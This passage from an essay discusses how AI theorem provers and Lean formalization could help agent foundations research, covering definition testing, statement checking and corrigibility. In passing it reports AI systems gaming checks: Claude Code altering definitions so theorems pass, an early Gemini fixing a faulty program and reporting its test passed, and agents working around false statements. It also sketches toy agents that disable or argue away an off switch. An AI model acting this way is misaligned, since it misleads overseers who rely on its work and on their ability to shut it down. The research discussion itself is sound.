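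So far AI seems to have helped less with concepts than with proofs. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 forum thread, a collaborator of David Lorell's reports that models sometimes completed technically dense but conceptually simple proofs, but were almost always useless for anything novel. The collaborator was still testing Claude Fable and Sol and had not yet reached a verdict. Lorell's AI-assisted proof about natural latents suggests that such judgments about proofs go out of date quickly. It is weaker evidence about AI's help with concepts, because Lorell and Wentworth had supplied those.

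### What a proof adds

Proofs help researchers find good definitions. A researcher proposes a definition, works out what follows from it, finds a consequence that is clearly wrong and revises the definition. If each round requires a month of proving, the researcher can try about a dozen definitions a year. If a prover does the same work overnight, the limit becomes how fast the researcher can think of new definitions. This is the main argument for expecting provers to speed up agent foundations, even if much of the work is searching for the right formalization.

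A sceptic can answer that researchers in this field want to understand agents, and that a proof nobody has read doesn't help them do so. Mathematics offers some evidence for this. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe an AI-generated formalization of sphere-packing results that the original human team threw away because cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again. Avigad and colleagues also say that part of the joy of formalizing by hand is discovering that one can make a concept more elegant or useful by adjusting it. Someone who receives a finished proof from a machine misses that chance.

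But the theorems in that example were not seriously in doubt. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof mattered much more for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, whose written proof is mostly incomprehensible. Conjectures in agent foundations are more like the Navier–Stokes case. The first attempted proof about natural latents had a flaw, so reliable confirmation of the result was worth having even before anyone had studied the argument. A refutation can be even more useful, since counterexamples are often short enough to understand, as was the case for the stronger natural-latents conjecture.

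Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that as machines take over proving, deciding which questions are worth asking becomes a central part of a mathematician's work. He thinks AI can help people explore questions but can't decide what matters to them. Pure mathematicians can choose questions partly by taste. Researchers in agent foundations have less freedom, because a beautiful definition is no use to them if it fits no real agent.

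### Testing a definition with a prover

A prover could help with a first attempt to define an agent that accepts being shut down. At each step the agent can work, shut down or disable its off switch. Nobody can press the switch once the agent has disabled it.

```
def AcceptsShutdown (π : History → Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ h, Reachable π h → pressed h → π h = Action.shutDown

example : ¬ AcceptsShutdown blocker := sorry
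```

`Reachable π h` means that an agent with policy π can reach history h, and `pressed h` means that someone has just pressed the switch. The policy `blocker` disables the switch on its first move, before anyone can press it, and then works forever. The last line is a sanity-check lemma, a statement that should be easy to prove if the definition is right.

This one is false because `blocker` never reaches a history in which someone presses the switch. The condition therefore holds trivially, and a prover would soon prove `AcceptsShutdown blocker`. An obvious repair is to delete `Reachable`, so that the agent must also obey in histories that its own policy prevents. `blocker` then fails, as it should. However, a slightly different policy still passes. It would shut down if anyone pressed the switch, but it always disables the switch first.

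We could add a rule against disabling the switch, but an agent that talks people out of pressing it would still pass, provided the model includes conversation. Each of these checks is easy for a prover. The researcher still has to do the hard parts, which are thinking of the next bad agent to try and deciding what the model should include.

Sometimes a failed proof reveals an error that nobody thought to test for. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* describes how this happened with the logic rule whose conditions an AI system had left out. Earlier checks missed the error, but an agent later kept failing to prove a theorem that used the rule, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced what the theorem depended on and found a missing condition. Without such help, agents tended to work around a false statement instead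 of correcting it, and then built more material on top.

Before the system tries to prove anything from a new declaration, it also searches for a proof of its negation, or for an object that satisfies the definition but shouldn't. If it finds either, it repairs the definition and redoes the proofs that depend on it. A further check guards against repairs that make the original claim stronger.

Proving a theorem that everyone already believes is an especially good test of its formal statement. Xena says that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the test can't catch every mistake, because if one entry on the list accidentally covered all groups,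 the theorem would be trivially true.

An open conjecture is a much worse test of a definition than an undisputed fact, because when a prover fails on the conjecture, the definition may be wrong, the conjecture may be false, or the prover may be too weak. It therefore makes sense to try a new definition of an agent on undisputed facts first. Agreement between independent definitions is also a reason to trust them, and it is why mathematicians came to trust the main definitions of a computable function in the 1930s.

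Even for settled subjects, people still do much of the work on definitions. The logic textbook already stated all its definitions, yet experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. In the resulting benchmark, the best of 17 models succeeded on 20.3% of the tasks that involved translating the book into Lean. That score may understate what the models can do, because a translation counted only if a program could show that it matched the reference version. The project also used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3, which newer models have since surpassed.

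Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, found a similar pattern in a largely autonomous formalization of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. The first version compiled without any `sorry`, but an expert found serious problems in its definitions and in how general its theorems were. After revisions, a second review showed that the agents had responded well to local criticisms that a machine could check but were still weak at choosing definitions.

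### Checking what a statement means

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that the proof checker check the answer and a person check the question. In practice, the human check often lags behind. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

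A month later, Xena's post reported that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been checked in Lean.

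Reference statements can also be wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) compares AI translations of textbook exercises with reference versions in Lean. In two of its five case studies, the reference was wrong. One contained a bug, and the other was an "if and only if" statement with no real content.

Software can't take over this check completely. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully. Because the result is about all possible texts, a person can still check a particular definition or ask its author what it means.

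The mathematician with the funding proposal had a plan for dividing the work:

1. A person writes a short article in ordinary mathematical language, containing only the definitions and the theorems or conjectures. Notes explain any differences from the original research.
2. The same person writes a Lean file that follows the article, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. It includes sanity-check lemmas. A definition can also be a `sorry` if other statements in the file determine its meaning well enough.
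3. AI writes most of the proofs in a separate file.
4. Comparator, the program that lean-eval uses, checks the second file against the first.

The last step matters because the mathematician had seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. A fixed target file exposes any such change. To trust the result, a reader has to read the article and the target file, but none of the proofs. This works well if statements are much shorter than their proofs. It would be less attractive for a result like the classification of finite simple groups, with its 5,600 lines of definitions.

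Garg wants researchers to be able to formalize their papers without knowing Lean, with people and AI judges comparing the statements. This would involve more of the people who understand the original ideas, but they would depend on AI, or on a colleague who knows Lean, to tell them what the formal version says.

A LessWrong debate reaches a similar conclusion about where people should spend their time. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that formal code can be sloppy. One of its examples is a proof that a translated program behaves like the original, which may be almost worthless if it assumes that the program always halts. In another, an early version of Gemini had to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. It corrected the program while copying it, then reported that the test had passed.

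A commenter agrees that Lean has weaknesses but thinks it is closer to robust than the alternatives. The commenter writes the top-level statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are honest mistakes rather than AI manipulation. The post's main hope is better ways to work out and validate specifications, along with more secure proof checkers. It calls much stronger proof synthesis "the cherry on top".

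Bad formulations also waste proving time. The post mentions someone who stated a theorem in Lean in an unnecessarily difficult form. The prover Aristotle would not change that form, and it ran for over 24 hours on an almost hopeless proof. Some failures that seem to be due to a weak prover may therefore be due to how the theorem was stated.

### What four kinds of problem lack

Problems in agent foundations are at very different stages, so asking what the whole field lacks can be misleading. This table sorts four kinds of problem by what a researcher with a strong prover would have to find next.

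| Kind of problem | State of the definitions | Lean background | Scarcest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite probability, such as natural latents | settled | nearly all in Mathlib | a proof |
| MDPs, such as claims about most reward functions | mostly standard | incomplete and spread over several libraries | background, then agreement on "most" |
| Self-referential programs, such as FairBot | settled for particular programs | strong, but in unconnected libraries | a link between programs and arithmetic |
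| Corrigibility and similar notions | no agreement | impossible to say yet | a definition |

Anyone who can write down a conjecture in finite probability can give it to a prover the same day. If such a conjecture stays open, either it is hard or nobody has tried to prove it.

The missing background for MDPs is in textbooks and often in Isabelle, so researchers with enough money could have AI write it in Lean. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that Resolution, an AI safety startup, did this for a much harder subject, Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities, which is part of the background to a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. A researcher and AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Agents then carried it out in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines of Lean for an estimated $135,000. Resolution has already used the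 new library to extend the theory. Basic results about finite MDPs should cost far less to formalize.

What "most reward functions" means depends on the distribution over rewards, so adding the background mathematics to Lean's libraries would not settle it. A prover can work out the result for any given distribution, but someone still has to argue for which distribution is relevant.

**Self-referential programs** are a mixed case. Researchers agree on what FairBot does, and a prover could probably use known methods to build the missing link between programs and arithmetic. Definitions can still cause trouble, as in the dispute over Turing degrees, but both sides of that dispute understood each other's definitions and could prove how the definitions differed. The question of which modal agent is optimal has the same problem as corrigibility, because "optimal" still lacks a good definition.

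Corrigibility has no agreed definition to formalize in Lean. One reader of Altair's essay points out that an empty Python terminal does whatever you tell it to, so it is in a sense corrigible. Something seems to be missing from that description, but the reader finds it hard to say what. The example would be a good test for proposed definitions once researchers decide whether a correct one should count the terminal as corrigible.

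There may also be no definition to find. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI could automate safety research. A commenter replies that this depends on whether such research has anything to discover, and suspects that robust alignment of a superintelligence doesn't exist. Altair is fairly sure that a natural concept of corrigibility exists. Provers could help resolve this disagreement before anyone settles on a definition. If researchers can state a few properties that any corrigible agent should have, a prover can look for an agent that has them all, or for a proof that none exists.
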